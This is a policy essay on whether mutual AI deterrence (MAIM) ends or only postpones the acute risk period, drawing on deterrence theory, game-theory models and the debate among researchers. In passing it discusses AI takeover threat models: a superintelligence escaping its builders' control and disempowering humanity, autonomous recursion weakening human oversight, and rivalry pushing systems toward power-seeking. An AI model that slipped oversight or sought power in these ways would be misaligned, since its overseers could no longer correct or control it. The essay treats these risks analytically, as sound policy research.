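# Does mutual AI deterrence end the acute risk period or only postpone it?

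## What is mutual AI deterrence, and what would end the acute risk period?

Mutual AI deterrence is a situation in which rival states each hold back from building superintelligence because they expect the others to sabotage the attempt. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The best-known version of the idea comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former CEO of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then CEO of Scale AI. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the nuclear age.

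Researchers who worry about catastrophe from AI often use the term "acute risk period" for the time during which someone could build an uncontrolled or world-dominating AI and nothing reliably prevents it. Mutual deterrence might end that period or only prolong it.

### Why a state would fear a rival's superintelligence

If a rival builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, the danger is that it will dominate other states. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, worry less about any particular weapon than about the speed of development. A state with sole use of superhuman scientists and engineers could field new weapons faster than anyone else could counter them, possibly fast enough to undermine nuclear deterrence. Strategists call a lead that large a decisive strategic advantage, and Hendrycks and colleagues call it a strategic monopoly. Promises of good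 behaviour would not help much. Russia would not be reassured by an American promise of peaceful intent, and Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the writing on MAIM, finds it hard to imagine any American commitment that would still bind once ordinary international pressure had stopped working.

If the rival loses control of its AI, the AI could disempower everyone, including its builders. Beijing would see the United States losing control as no better than the United States succeeding, and America's allies would also have reason to fear a loss of control.

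Both dangers arise from what Hendrycks and colleagues call intelligence recursion, which is fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. The term excludes research that people direct with AI's help. Critics had pointed out that the United States and China seemed only months apart in AI, too close for either to dominate. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that recursion could turn a small lead into a huge one because research would run at machine speed. Human oversight would also be weakest during recursion, so the chance of losing control would be highest.

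The military step in this argument is open to doubt. Delaney points out that disarming a nuclear power is very hard. A state can keep its command systems off any network, and an attack that missed a few dozen warheads would leave enough to retaliate. If AI progress is gradual, a state that trails the leader might also stay close enough to be safe. But deterrence depends on what governments believe, and a government that fears disempowerment may act on that fear even if it is mistaken. The evidence on whether China would have this fear is mixed. Influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models will ever scale to superintelligence. Still, Delaney estimates about a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone reached superintelligence.

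### How the threat of sabotage works

The comparison with nuclear weapons is misleading about how MAIM deters. Under MAD, a state that suffers a nuclear attack destroys the attacker in return. This is deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm beyond the failure of the act. MAIM relies mainly on deterrence by denial, which discourages an act by making it likely to fail. In this case, rivals disable a threatening AI project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja prefer to compare MAIM to the American effort to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that because MAIM relies on denial, it needs no secure second strike, and the threat can work even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage.

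Denial is feasible because the target is so large. Hendrycks and Khoja observed in September 2025 that frontier AI takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, sits in data centres too large and too hot to put underground easily, and depends on a fragile supply chain. Defending all of this would take time and money that a state in a race would rather spend on the race.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the threat as an escalation ladder that runs from espionage, which the great powers already practise, through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. The danger of a wider war grows at each rung. A state can use the lower rungs to show alarm while there is still room to talk. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to discuss in advance where the lines lie, accept some transparency, and avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that a rival would read as preparation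 to race ahead. The last request is unusual in defence planning because it requires each side to leave its most valuable projects partly exposed.

Hendrycks and Khoja would have states first draw the line at intelligence recursion, in which AI automates AI research, and act to stop a rival that crosses it. David Abecassis, one of their critics, replies that recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years, and that with better transparency states could enforce earlier lines with wider safety margins. Delaney objects that research can be automated by degrees, so a state could advance gradually without ever giving its rivals a clear reason to act. Deterrence can work without a precise line, since no one knows exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response and no one has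 tried to find out. But the less clear the line is, the more easily states could misjudge it, and that risk lasts as long as the standoff does.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a policy research institute, raise a more basic objection. A state loses its AI programme whether it halts the programme itself or presses on and suffers sabotage, so it might as well press on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that pressing on has serious drawbacks of its own. The state must pay to protect its projects, which reveals its intentions, and it invites heavier measures. Threats aimed at the riskiest methods may also push it towards safer ones. This reply seems right for a government with something to lose from a crisis, but it is much less convincing for one that already expects to lose the race and sees a gamble as its only option.

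A standoff might not form at all. Delaney separates MAIM as a description, which holds that fear of sabotage will restrain the leading power, from MAIM as a recommendation, which holds that people should try to bring that restraint about. He gives the descriptive version about a 25% chance of being right by multiplying three probabilities: 70% that China would expect disempowerment, 60% that it would then use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and 60% that the United States would then back down. These are one analyst's guesses, and six months is a low threshold, but they are a useful caution because estimates of how long a standoff would last assume that one forms, which Delaney thinks will probably not happen.

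### The acute risk period and the pivotal act

The idea of an acute risk period comes from people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe. In an early statement of the idea, part of a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards from a good long-run future. It argued that humanity still knows too little to choose such a future well, so it first needs a stable period in which to gain knowledge and judgement. Before that can begin, the acute risk period, when AI threatens catastrophe within a few decades, has to end, because people under that threat would rush irreversible decisions and probably make them badly.

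MIRI expected that someone would have to end the acute risk period with a technology capable of removing the danger, rather than wait for it to pass. It thought the most likely source was an early artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with roughly the breadth of human ability) working on a small set of concrete engineering tasks. The system should be aligned, meaning it reliably does what its makers intend, and should have no more capability than the tasks require. A careful project would have to build it, with enough of a lead over competitors to take the time needed to make it safe.

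Using such a system to end the danger became known as a pivotal act. The entry on the term at LessWrong, a forum where much of this thinking took place, defines it strictly, as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The strict wording is meant to exclude claims that rest on a long chain of causes, since almost anything can be linked to the fate of the world that way. By late 2021 researchers were using the term for good events that drastically changed the situation, either securing success or making it much more likely.

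An analogy in the same entry helps explain when delay matters. A dealer draws cards from a deck until an ace appears. The aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for disastrous. A joker that permanently stopped any ace from being drawn would matter enormously, as would a card that changed the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red. A card that made the dealer 1% slower would not, because the same aces would still be in the deck. The entry does count one way of gaining time as pivotal, in which an AI copies fifty human researchers into computers and runs them at ten thousand times normal speed, so that they can do decades or centuries of unhurried work on alignment while little time passes outside. Gaining time can therefore be pivotal if there is enough of it and the right people use it to work on alignment.

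Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish MAIM from a pivotal act. A pivotal act of the kind MIRI had in mind is a single action by one project, using an AI more powerful than anyone else's. MAIM needs several states, none of which has to possess superintelligence, and it relies on means of sabotage that they largely have today. It also has to keep working, because the target of a successful act of sabotage can rebuild, whereas nobody can restart the danger after a successful pivotal act.

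Mutual deterrence also conflicts with MIRI's route out of the acute risk period, which depends on a careful project having a technological edge that deterrence would deny to everyone. To a rival government, a responsible laboratory about to make the world safe looks the same as one about to take it over, so effective deterrence would stop both. It would remove one way the period might end badly, but also the way MIRI expected it to end well, so another way to end it would have to be found.

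### State risk and step risk

The distinction between state risks and step risks, which seems to originate with Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), makes the trade clearer. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* defines a state risk as one that comes from being in a certain condition and grows with the time spent there. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving into a new condition, and the entry gives AI as perhaps the clearest example. The risk arises when the move begins, and its size does not generally depend on how long the move takes. State risks are a reason to leave the condition soon, while step risks give no general reason to hurry or to wait.

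Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares choosing when to develop superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease deciding when to have surgery. Untreated, the disease carries a small risk of death each day, which accumulates over time. Surgery carries a large immediate risk but offers many healthy years if it succeeds. The patient may be better off waiting for a better surgeon, but not indefinitely. The disease stands for life without superintelligence, in which people keep dying of illness and old age and civilization faces other hazards.

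A standoff replaces an immediate step risk with a state risk that lasts as long as the standoff does, followed by a step risk at the end. Without a standoff, the leading states would presumably race, and humanity would build superintelligence early, with whatever safety methods existed by then. With one, superintelligence is delayed, but the arrangement could fail in the meantime, for example if a government misreads its intelligence and strikes, or if a covert project escapes detection. Humanity would still face the risk of building superintelligence later, unless states resolved never to build it and kept to that.

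Hendrycks and Khoja would object to part of this accounting. They argue that misjudged strikes and sudden breakthroughs are hazards of any contest over superintelligence, not specific to MAIM. That is fair for the early years. Over a longer period, though, a standoff carries its hazards for as long as it lasts, whereas a race ends soon, for better or worse.

The exchange can still be a very good one. Bostrom cites a simple model by Binder, from 2021, in which the best moment to take the step comes when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. Write *q* for the chance that the transition would go well if it happened today, and *h* for the chance that the standoff collapses disastrously within the next year. Waiting one more year improves the overall odds as long as

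(1 − *h*) × *q* next year > *q* today.

With invented figures of 50% for *q* and 2% for *h*, *q* must rise to a little over 51% during the year for waiting to be worth the risk. If safety work has stalled, waiting is not worth even a very small risk of collapse. The inequality is too pessimistic in treating every collapse as a total loss, since some would only restart the race. It also leaves out the benefits that people forgo in the meantime, which are Bostrom's main concern.

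A standoff that needed no exit would have to meet a more demanding standard. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord describes a condition called existential security, in which the risk of losing humanity's long-term potential is low and stays low. A small risk that never shrinks only postpones catastrophe, though possibly for a long time. At a constant 1% per century, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average. If the risk began at 1% and shrank by a tenth each century, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe would be better than 90%.

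### Three readings of the standoff, and how to tell them apart

Supporters and critics of MAIM often argue about different things because they have different futures in mind for it. It could be a durable end state that is enough on its own, a holding pattern that delays superintelligence and then fails, or a bridge to something that lasts. Each reading implies a different state of the world some years into a standoff.

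If the standoff is a durable end state, it would need a very low breakdown rate, meaning the chance per year that it fails given that it has held so far. The rate would also have to stay low without any further bargain. Nobody can measure it directly, but intelligence agencies and outside researchers can at least estimate how much larger the smallest project capable of reaching superintelligence is than the smallest project that rivals can find and disable. For the standoff to last, that margin would have to hold steady or widen as technology improves, and states that newly become capable of reaching superintelligence would have to come under the same threat as the old ones. A period of calm would be weak evidence of durability, because a standoff with a 5% chance of failing each year would still have about a 60% chance of lasting its first decade.

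A holding pattern, in which deterrence delays the danger without reducing it, would look just as calm at the start. Over time, though, dangerous projects become smaller and easier to hide, so the margin for stopping them narrows. Sabotaged projects come back, and each intervention gains less time than the one before. Governments talk but build nothing that would restrain anyone if the threat of sabotage lapsed. Safety research moves so slowly that the world is hardly better prepared for deterrence to collapse in the tenth year than in the first.

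Whether deterrence is a bridge to a more reliable arrangement depends on what would be left if the threat of sabotage disappeared overnight. If it is a bridge, we would expect states to accept measures they had refused before the standoff, such as inspectors in their data centres or checks on where their chips are. They would come to rely on those checks more than on spies, and resort to sabotage less. We would also expect the eventual step to more advanced AI to become safer, because alignment researchers had used the time. Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed MAIM, see it as a bridge and do not intend the standoff to last for decades. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise want it to hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement that they can verify more reliably.

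Delaney argues that both sides in a standoff would have an interest in developing verification, so the standoff is likely to produce it. But he also thinks that whether a standoff lasts for years or decades depends crucially on verification, because a state that cannot tell whether its rivals are complying has a motive to break out before they do. The standoff therefore has to hold while verification is still being developed. In the early years, it may be impossible to tell whether a standoff will end the acute risk period or only postpone it. The outcome depends mostly on whether dependable inspection arrives before the margin is lost.

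The answer may also depend on which states are considered. The United States and China could deter each other for a generation, but if another country reached superintelligence in that time, deterrence would only have postponed the acute risk period for the world as a whole.

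## How do supporters and critics expect the standoff to end?

Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed MAIM, only briefly describe how the standoff would end. At the end of *Superintelligence Strategy*, they picture states that have grown rich on less dangerous AI and become less hostile to one another, and that then build superintelligence together. Critics mostly grant that a standoff could slow AI development for a while, but they doubt the later steps, especially that the country in the lead would wait for its rivals.

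### The proposed way out

If a government cannot tell whether a rival's data centre is doing ordinary work or preparing for an intelligence recursion, it may attack the data centre to be safe. Fear of such sabotage gives the owner a reason to let outsiders check. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (2025), a forum post introducing the paper (ASI means artificial superintelligence), Hendrycks wrote that states could use their ability to disable each other's projects as leverage to demand transparency. He suggested that an AI might inspect a project's code and tell the inspecting state only whether the project complied.

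Checks of this kind would allow several states to share control of an off-switch for a dangerous project. A government alarmed by a rival's project could then stop it under an agreed procedure instead of launching a cyberattack.

Meanwhile, states would keep competing over AI, but not over who gets superintelligence. In the Lawfare podcast *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks expected the rivalry to move into robotics, chip-making and drones. He compared this to the later Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union remained rivals but made agreements and stopped seeking a nuclear monopoly. As AI spread through the economy, living standards would rise, leaders would see more to gain from trade, and détente could follow.

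Only then would states begin a slow intelligence recursion under multilateral supervision, with what Hendrycks and colleagues call "low risk tolerance" and "negotiated benefit-sharing". Intelligence recursion would therefore end the standoff that exists to prevent it, but by then several states would be running it together, with no rival to beat.

### How long supporters want it to last

Hendrycks and colleagues label the standoff "Stable" in one figure. They also write that it may postpone superintelligence and that it is "not meant to persist for decades". Strategists usually call deterrence stable when neither side would gain by moving first under present conditions, so the label need not mean the standoff would last if those conditions changed. Hendrycks was more guarded in the forum post, where he called MAIM a potentially stable regime that could require care to maintain.

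In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja hoped that mutual AI deterrence would work "for some years", followed by "a more verifiably stable deterrence regime". They credit nuclear deterrence with a longer record, saying it has helped prevent nuclear war throughout this century and much of the last.

Their bridge therefore leads, at least at first, to another form of deterrence. States would add inspections and checks on chip locations to spying and sabotage, but they would still threaten to disable violators. Their essay ends there, while the original paper goes on to a later step, jointly supervised superintelligence. Verified deterrence would make the acute risk period safer but would not end it, because a state could still break the arrangement and build superintelligence alone. To end the period, states would have to complete the joint project safely or maintain verified deterrence indefinitely.

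Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence leads naturally towards verification, because a standoff gives governments a strong reason to accept inspectors, which they would otherwise be slow to do. Wary rivals would also reject a voluntary halt unless they could detect and block violations. Critics object that a standoff may need the transparency it is supposed to produce. Hendrycks and Khoja say that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty, but that the more stable forms include verification and enforcement, which implies that a standoff based only on spies and threats is less stable.

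### Would wealth bring détente?

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, accept that economic growth could ease tensions between rivals and make scarcity a less common cause of conflict. Advanced AI might also help states monitor arms control agreements and make commitments they could not later escape.

But they also describe how the same growth could lead to war. Since Thucydides, analysts have blamed wars on uneven growth, which shifts power from one state to another and makes the declining state afraid. A state can become much richer and still feel less safe because its rival is growing faster. AI would make shifts in power faster and harder to judge. Governments can count planes and missiles, but measures of AI capability are imprecise, so two rivals could easily disagree about who is ahead.

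Economic growth might also make it harder for states to wait. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, consider a case in which the United States and China have somehow convinced each other that neither will seek a decisive strategic advantage. The two countries might still rush to superintelligence for economic reasons. If less advanced AI had already produced a boom, voters and investors would have good reason to expect a larger one from the next advance.

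Détente therefore looks like the weakest step in the path. Hendrycks and colleagues say only that it could take root, and they give no reason why the states that gained least from AI should become friendlier. Early agreement on how to divide the gains might make détente more likely, but states would have to reach it while they still distrusted each other.

### Who sets the acceptable risk, and who shares the benefits?

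Hendrycks and colleagues cite the physicist Arthur Compton as an example of low risk tolerance. During the American atomic bomb project, Compton would accept no more than about a three-in-a-million chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. States racing for superintelligence would tolerate much more risk, because each would weigh the danger of losing control of its own AI against the danger of being dominated by a rival. Joint supervision is supposed to remove this pressure to accept more risk.

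The exit path would not settle what the limit should be. It leaves the partners to negotiate whether each of them can switch the project off or a majority can overrule the most cautious government. If every partner can switch it off, the most cautious government decides how fast the project moves, and a less cautious one has a reason to leave and continue alone. If a majority can overrule the cautious government, that government faces a risk it never accepted and may go back to threatening sabotage.

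Compton's colleagues could calculate whether the atmosphere would burn, but no one also knows how to show that a recursion meets a limit like his. Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, think that AI researchers understand very little about how their systems work and have no robust way to control them. They say it could take decades of dedicated research before anyone can be justifiably confident that development can resume without catastrophe. Hendrycks is less pessimistic, but in the March 2025 interview he put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI at about 50%, down from about 80% some years before. His estimate covers every way AI could go wrong, not just a supervised project, but it indicates roughly how far the risk would have to fall to meet such a limit.

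This creates a timing problem. If safe recursion needs decades of research, a standoff that lasts only a few years would end too soon, and the verified regime that follows would have to last for the remaining time. The standoff might be long enough if the research takes only a few years, but the supervisors would then need unusually fast progress in safety or a less strict limit than Compton's.

A promise to share the benefits is hard to trust because most of them would arrive after superintelligence exists, when a dominant state could ignore the promise. Delaney considers building the promise into the AI as a possible remedy. The United States could write into the specifications for its models that they must never help overthrow a foreign government, and must block attempts to create a successor without the same rule. He suspects that the United States would be reluctant to accept such a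 strict limit. It would also have to convince China that the rule governed the AI's behaviour, which nobody can yet demonstrate for a superintelligent system.

A joint project might do better, because no state would have sole control. Barnett and Scher list benefit-sharing and credible promises of non-aggression among the things that might help states move beyond threats of sabotage, but only as research questions. The exit path also leaves open how much of the benefit would go to countries that cannot sabotage anyone. They could not bargain for a share by threatening the project, even though they would bear the risk of its failure.

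### Why would the stronger side wait?

A state far ahead in AI gives up more by waiting than one that is behind. The game-theory model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps explain why nuclear deterrence is a poor guide to what such a state would do. In the nuclear case, a state considering a first strike compares the prize with the likely cost. It is indifferent between striking and waiting when the value of success, *V*, is

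*V* = (*I* + (1 − π) × *D*) / π,

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used, *D* is the damage from retaliation, and *I* is the cost of making the attempt. A secure second strike makes π tiny and *D* enormous, so hardly any prize is worth the attempt.

In the model of a race for artificial general intelligence, there is no credible second strike, and the follower loses whether or not the leader keeps control of its AI. So although holding back would keep the follower safe in a nuclear standoff, it does not in this race.

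MAIM tries to restore restraint through denial, by lowering the leader's chance of success. The same formula can be applied to a bid for superintelligence, using invented figures. Suppose the attempt costs 1 unit and has a 50% chance of success. If failure brought retaliation costing 20 units, the leader would need a prize worth more than 22 to go ahead. Without retaliation, a prize worth more than 2 would be enough. Sabotage that cut the chance of success to 10% would raise that threshold to 10. Denial can therefore restrain a leader without any retaliation, but the restraint weakens as soon as the leader finds a way to protect its project. The size of the prize also matters, because a government that expects superintelligence to bring lasting dominance might value it at far more than 10 times the cost of trying.

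The leader would have more to lose from failure if pressing on also invited the heavier measures that Hendrycks and Khoja describe, as long as the leader believed its rivals would take them.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that a government would go to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and many policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. But they do not rule it out. The United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a state might do so again if it could see a rival's AI going through an intelligence explosion. On this view, the threat would be most believable when the least time was left to negotiate. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to become willing to act sooner. Intelligence agencies already have a mandate to spy on rival technology and prepare attacks on it. Norms can also change quickly,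 and they point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

Delaney gives some reasons why the United States might accept restraint. Most Americans do not regard world dominance as a priority, and most would want to avoid a nuclear war. A settlement that left both the United States and China standing would meet most American aims. China would probably agree to limit its own AI in return, and an American president could present the slowdown as a response to safety concerns rather than a concession to Beijing. But hawks might see any concession as weakness, and Washington might assume China was bluffing, since many of its past "final warnings" came to nothing. Recent rhetoric does not suggest much patience. Rendall and colleagues cite a September 2026 New York Times report that quoted President Trump as declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that America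 would stay ahead.

The argument for waiting is strongest when the leading government sees a serious chance of losing control of its own AI. Such a government may gain from delay even if its rivals are weak. A government that expects to control superintelligence gives up a victory by waiting. Deterrence can give it a reason to wait, but only while the threat lasts.

### A halt instead of a joint project

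Barnett and Scher hope for a different ending. In 2017 MIRI wanted a careful AI project to end the acute risk period. By 2025, Barnett and Scher wanted states to build an "Off Switch", by which they mean the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and then to use it for an international halt. They compare this with three other futures. In one, the American government races to dominate AI. In another, private companies continue with light regulation. The last, which they call "Threat of Sabotage", resembles MAIM. They rate each future on four dangers:

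| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

"Lock-in" means the world becomes stuck with harmful values or institutions, such as a permanent global dictatorship. The ratings are the judgement of two researchers, Barnett and Scher, who favour a halt, and would be more persuasive with probabilities. Still, the two judge that threats of sabotage carry a lower risk of losing control than a race does, but a high risk of war. They describe the stability of such a standoff as "ambiguous".

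They think it depends mainly on how well states can see each other's projects, how well they can sabotage them, and how long a state would need to break out (advance secretly beyond the permitted level). Rivals have to detect and stop a breakout within that time. States can make this easier by opening their projects to monitoring. They could also slow a breakout by dismantling data centres and chip factories, much as naval powers scrapped ships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. If AI that can automate research already exists, they might also have to delete it and go back to weaker systems, though it would be hard to prove that nobody had kept a copy.

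Security has to fall within a narrow range, strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing an AI but weak enough for rival governments to see what is happening and intervene. Barnett and Scher also ask whether repeated sabotage would keep working as each side learned to defend itself. If it did not, the standoff would eventually become unstable.

With enough monitoring and a long enough breakout time, a standoff begins to look like Barnett and Scher's Off Switch. Both they and Hendrycks and colleagues want states to be able to watch and stop each other's most dangerous work, but they differ over what happens next. Hendrycks and colleagues would eventually use the period of calm to begin a supervised recursion, while Barnett and Scher would stop work at the frontier until researchers could justify restarting it. A halt lets states put off agreeing on a tolerable level of risk, but they would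 have to maintain it indefinitely if researchers could never justify restarting. Barnett and Scher themselves call the Off Switch and halt an incomplete strategy.

### Cooperation with or without the threat

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) are more confident that states should avoid a race than about how they can avoid it. People who favour racing often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this overstates the gains from racing, since the winner might lose control of its AI or fail to achieve dominance. They also think cooperation would make joint restraint more valuable. They rank the outcomes for each state, from best to worst, as both holding back, racing alone, both racing, and holding back alone. Game theorists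 call this a stag hunt. Each state should hold back if it is confident enough that the other will, so assurance can achieve some of what would require threats in a prisoner's dilemma.

A leader that accepted the ranking would have another reason to wait, because it would prefer joint restraint even if nobody could sabotage its AI. But a leader convinced that it could control superintelligence might reject the ranking and prefer to race alone.

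Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see deterrence as a possible way to gain time for cooperation. A longer delay gives researchers and governments more chances to find solutions, and cooperation makes success more likely each year. They do not expect deterrence to stop AI permanently, because better algorithms and chips would eventually make large data centres unnecessary. They are also unsure that states should try it. If AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, states could threaten them only with missiles, and a mistaken belief about one data centre could start a nuclear crisis.

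They also worry about how a long standoff would affect the AI itself. Each state would want systems that favoured it and worked against its rivals, and this might encourage the systems to seek power. It is unclear how much this would add to the danger, since states would presumably train AI to serve their own interests anyway. But it matters for any plan to end the standoff through joint supervision, because the partners would bring systems they had built to defeat one another.

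Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that states should pursue cooperation with determination, but they remain uncertain about deterrence, which might create enough hostility to prevent cooperation. Hendrycks and Khoja see less need to choose between the two, since they expect a danger of escalation with or without MAIM and argue that threats can push reluctant states into agreements that benefit everyone. The disagreement is partly about whether a race has already begun. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought in 2025 that it had not, and warned that acting as though it had could start one. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues, including both of them, still judged that China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence. They urged the United States to improve AI safety both alone and with others, and to avoid provoking a race. If they are right, the United States could try assurance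 before relying on threats.

### Is the standoff worth having?

A reader who recommended Hendrycks's post to the forum complained that the paper presented what its authors wanted to happen as inevitable. Delaney avoids this by separating whether MAIM is a good recommendation from whether it will happen, which he puts at 25%. To judge the recommendation, he compares a standoff that leads to nuclear war, a standoff that leads to a negotiated slowdown, and an American race that China does nothing to stop.

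Delaney values the slowdown by multiplying the chance of solving alignment in the extra time by the value of a future that the United States and China share. He values the American race in the same way, using the chance of solving alignment without the extra time and the value of a future that the United States dominates. If nuclear war counts as zero and a standoff always ends in either war or a slowdown, the standoff is better when

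(1 − *w*) × *a* × *s* > *b* × *u*,

where *w* is the chance of nuclear war, *a* and *b* are the chances of solving alignment with and without the extra time, and *s* and *u* are the values of the shared and American-led futures.

Suppose the extra time raises the chance of solving alignment from 40% to 60%. Someone who thought the two futures equally good should accept a standoff with up to a one-in-three chance of nuclear war. Someone who thought the shared future only 80% as good should accept up to one in six. These figures are also invented, and giving nuclear war a value of zero is crude, because many people would survive most nuclear wars and some would rebuild. But the comparison shows why people who agree about the danger of AI can disagree about MAIM, since they may differ about how much a delay would help alignment or how bad it would be to share the future with China.

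The successful case in this comparison already includes a long, negotiated slowdown. A standoff that held for only a few years before giving way to a race would need a separate entry. That entry would use the value of the race, with *b* improved only as much as researchers had managed during the standoff.

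## Does sabotage end a programme or only delay it?

MAIM works by denial, so it depends on rivals being able to make a superintelligence project fail. A standoff might need very few attacks if sabotage could end a project, but if sabotage only causes delay, rivals must attack again each time the project recovers, and a determined government might accept the losses and carry on. No state is known to have sabotaged a rival's bid for superintelligence, so the evidence comes from arguments, a few exercises and attacks on nuclear programmes. Of the best-known nuclear cases, only Syria's programme clearly ended. Iraq went on to build a larger programme in secret, Iran recovered from a cyberattack within a few years, and inspectors have lost track of Iran's enriched uranium since the 2025 bombing.

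### What a threat has to achieve

David Abecassis, who doubts that anyone could react in time to an intelligence recursion, set out a checklist for deterrence in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). For one state to deter another from some act, he argues, seven things have to be true:

1. The rival cannot commit the act without crossing a red line.
2. The state making the threat can monitor that line.
3. It can also communicate the line clearly.
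4. Its ability to carry out the threat is credible.
5. Its will to do so is credible.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the rival stands to gain.
7. The rival responds to costs and benefits.

Whether sabotage ends a project or only delays it affects how well a state can carry out its threat and how much the target would lose. Abecassis thinks MAIM is weak on both counts.

Abecassis expects that each kind of attack a state might try would slow a project without stopping it. The state could corrupt a training run, but developers track a model's performance closely during training and would probably notice. They could then return to the last good saved version and lose only the work done since. The state could use malware that destroys chips, but a large project's hardware may vary in design and have several operators, who could switch off the power before the damage spread. It would also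 struggle to hit enough of the hardware with missiles and drones, and it might not dare to use them because everyone would see the attack.

He argues that a government may not be deterred by the prospect of a year's delay if it expects superintelligence to bring lasting dominance.

Strategists often consider credible denial more stable than punishment and less likely to cause escalation. But when the prize is enormous, denial may deter only if it makes failure almost certain. If it cannot, the state making the threat will be tempted to add punishment by threatening targets unrelated to AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* already includes such attacks at the top of its escalation ladder. Weak sabotage could therefore turn a standoff into the more dangerous kind of deterrence that MAIM was supposed to avoid.

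Abecassis also gives a reason why weak sabotage might be enough. Governments, like people, often avoid gambles that are favourable on average. A high chance of losing a huge investment, or of starting a war, could deter cautious leaders even if the possible gain were larger. But fear of a rival could make the same leaders more willing to gamble.

Abecassis's most direct evidence comes from *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, two tabletop exercises in which players act out a race to advanced AI. The American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other in secret, but both kept progressing, more slowly. He had not seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development.

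He calls this a limited sample, and it is weaker evidence than it may seem. The organizers of a game decide how much damage an attack does, so the outcome partly reflects what they already believed about sabotage. Players also have only a few hours, whereas a real cyber command might spend years preparing to attack one project. The games are better evidence of what people choose to do. Players who could sabotage each other did so, and they kept racing.

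### Is it worse to be sabotaged than to stop?

Even effective sabotage might fail to deter if Rehman and his RAND colleagues Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr are right that a state loses about as much by stopping as by being sabotaged.

In the earlier formula for a leader's bid, this would mean the leader loses nothing by trying, so any chance of success would be worth taking. In the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Mueller makes the same point about denial in general, that making an act unlikely to succeed does little to discourage it if the actor has little to lose by trying.

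Hendrycks and Khoja reply, in effect, that the state faces a significant burden, because it has to pay for protection and face heavier measures. They doubt that any government would race regardless of the consequences if it expected this response, but add that MAIM would still be useful against one that did, because it would slow its progress.

The reply answers the claim that sabotage imposes no extra cost, but it also accepts that sabotage may only slow a determined state. That would be enough for a bridge if the slowdown lasted long enough for states to agree on something better, but not for a durable end state. Spending on protection slows the project this year but makes it harder to sabotage next year, so part of the cost that rivals impose helps the state escape the standoff.

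A leading state could try to stop the sabotage by threatening to sabotage its rival's AI in return. This may not work well, because a government with a weaker AI programme might sacrifice it to destroy a stronger one. Mueller compares this to a losing chess player who may be glad to trade a rook for the opponent's queen. The leader would then have to threaten something other than AI, such as the rival's military or economy, and the rival might not believe it would go that far.

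### When delay is enough

Dominance through AI requires a lead, which a delay can remove without ending the project. Many other technologies still benefit a state that acquires them late. A nuclear weapon that takes two extra years to build, for example, still protects its owner. Abecassis argues as though the same were true of dominance through AI.

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney, 2025) puts China about six months behind the United States. Six months is also the shortest delay that Delaney counts as successful sabotage in his later review. On those figures, an attack that delayed American projects by six months would have wiped out the American lead. A defender of MAIM commented under the article that stealing a rival's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) is arguably a form of maiming because it narrows the gap, even though it destroys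 nothing.

This makes delay more valuable than it first appears, but only while the follower is close behind. During an intelligence recursion, six months might separate two very different levels of capability. A follower that caught up would also become a target. Each side would then keep delaying the other, much as in the exercises, while both still moved towards superintelligence.

Whether repeated delays add up to a halt depends on how often the attacks come. Suppose rivals attack a project every *m* months, and each attack destroys *d* months of work. On average, the project advances at

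1 − *d*/*m*

of its normal speed. If attacks come every six months and each one costs three months of work, the project runs at half speed, and a three-year effort takes about six years. If each attack costs six months of work, the project never finishes. So sabotage could stop a programme without any single attack being decisive, but the attackers would have to do damage as fast as the project recovered, and keep doing it for as long as the other side wanted to finish.

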